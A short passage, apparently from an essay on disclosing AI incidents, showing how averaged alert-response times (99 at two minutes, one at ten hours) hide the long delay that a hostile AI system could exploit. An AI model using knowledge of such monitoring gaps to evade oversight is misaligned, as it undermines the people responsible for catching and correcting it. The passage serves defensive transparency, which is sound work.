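Openness helps others learn how to prevent the same accident, but it gives up some of the advantage of surprise. Publishing only averages can still withhold much of what others would learn. Suppose a company responds to 99 alerts in two minutes each and to one in ten hours. Its average response time is about eight minutes, which sounds good but hides the ten-hour delay. That delay is what other companies most need to know about, and also what would be most useful to a hostile system.
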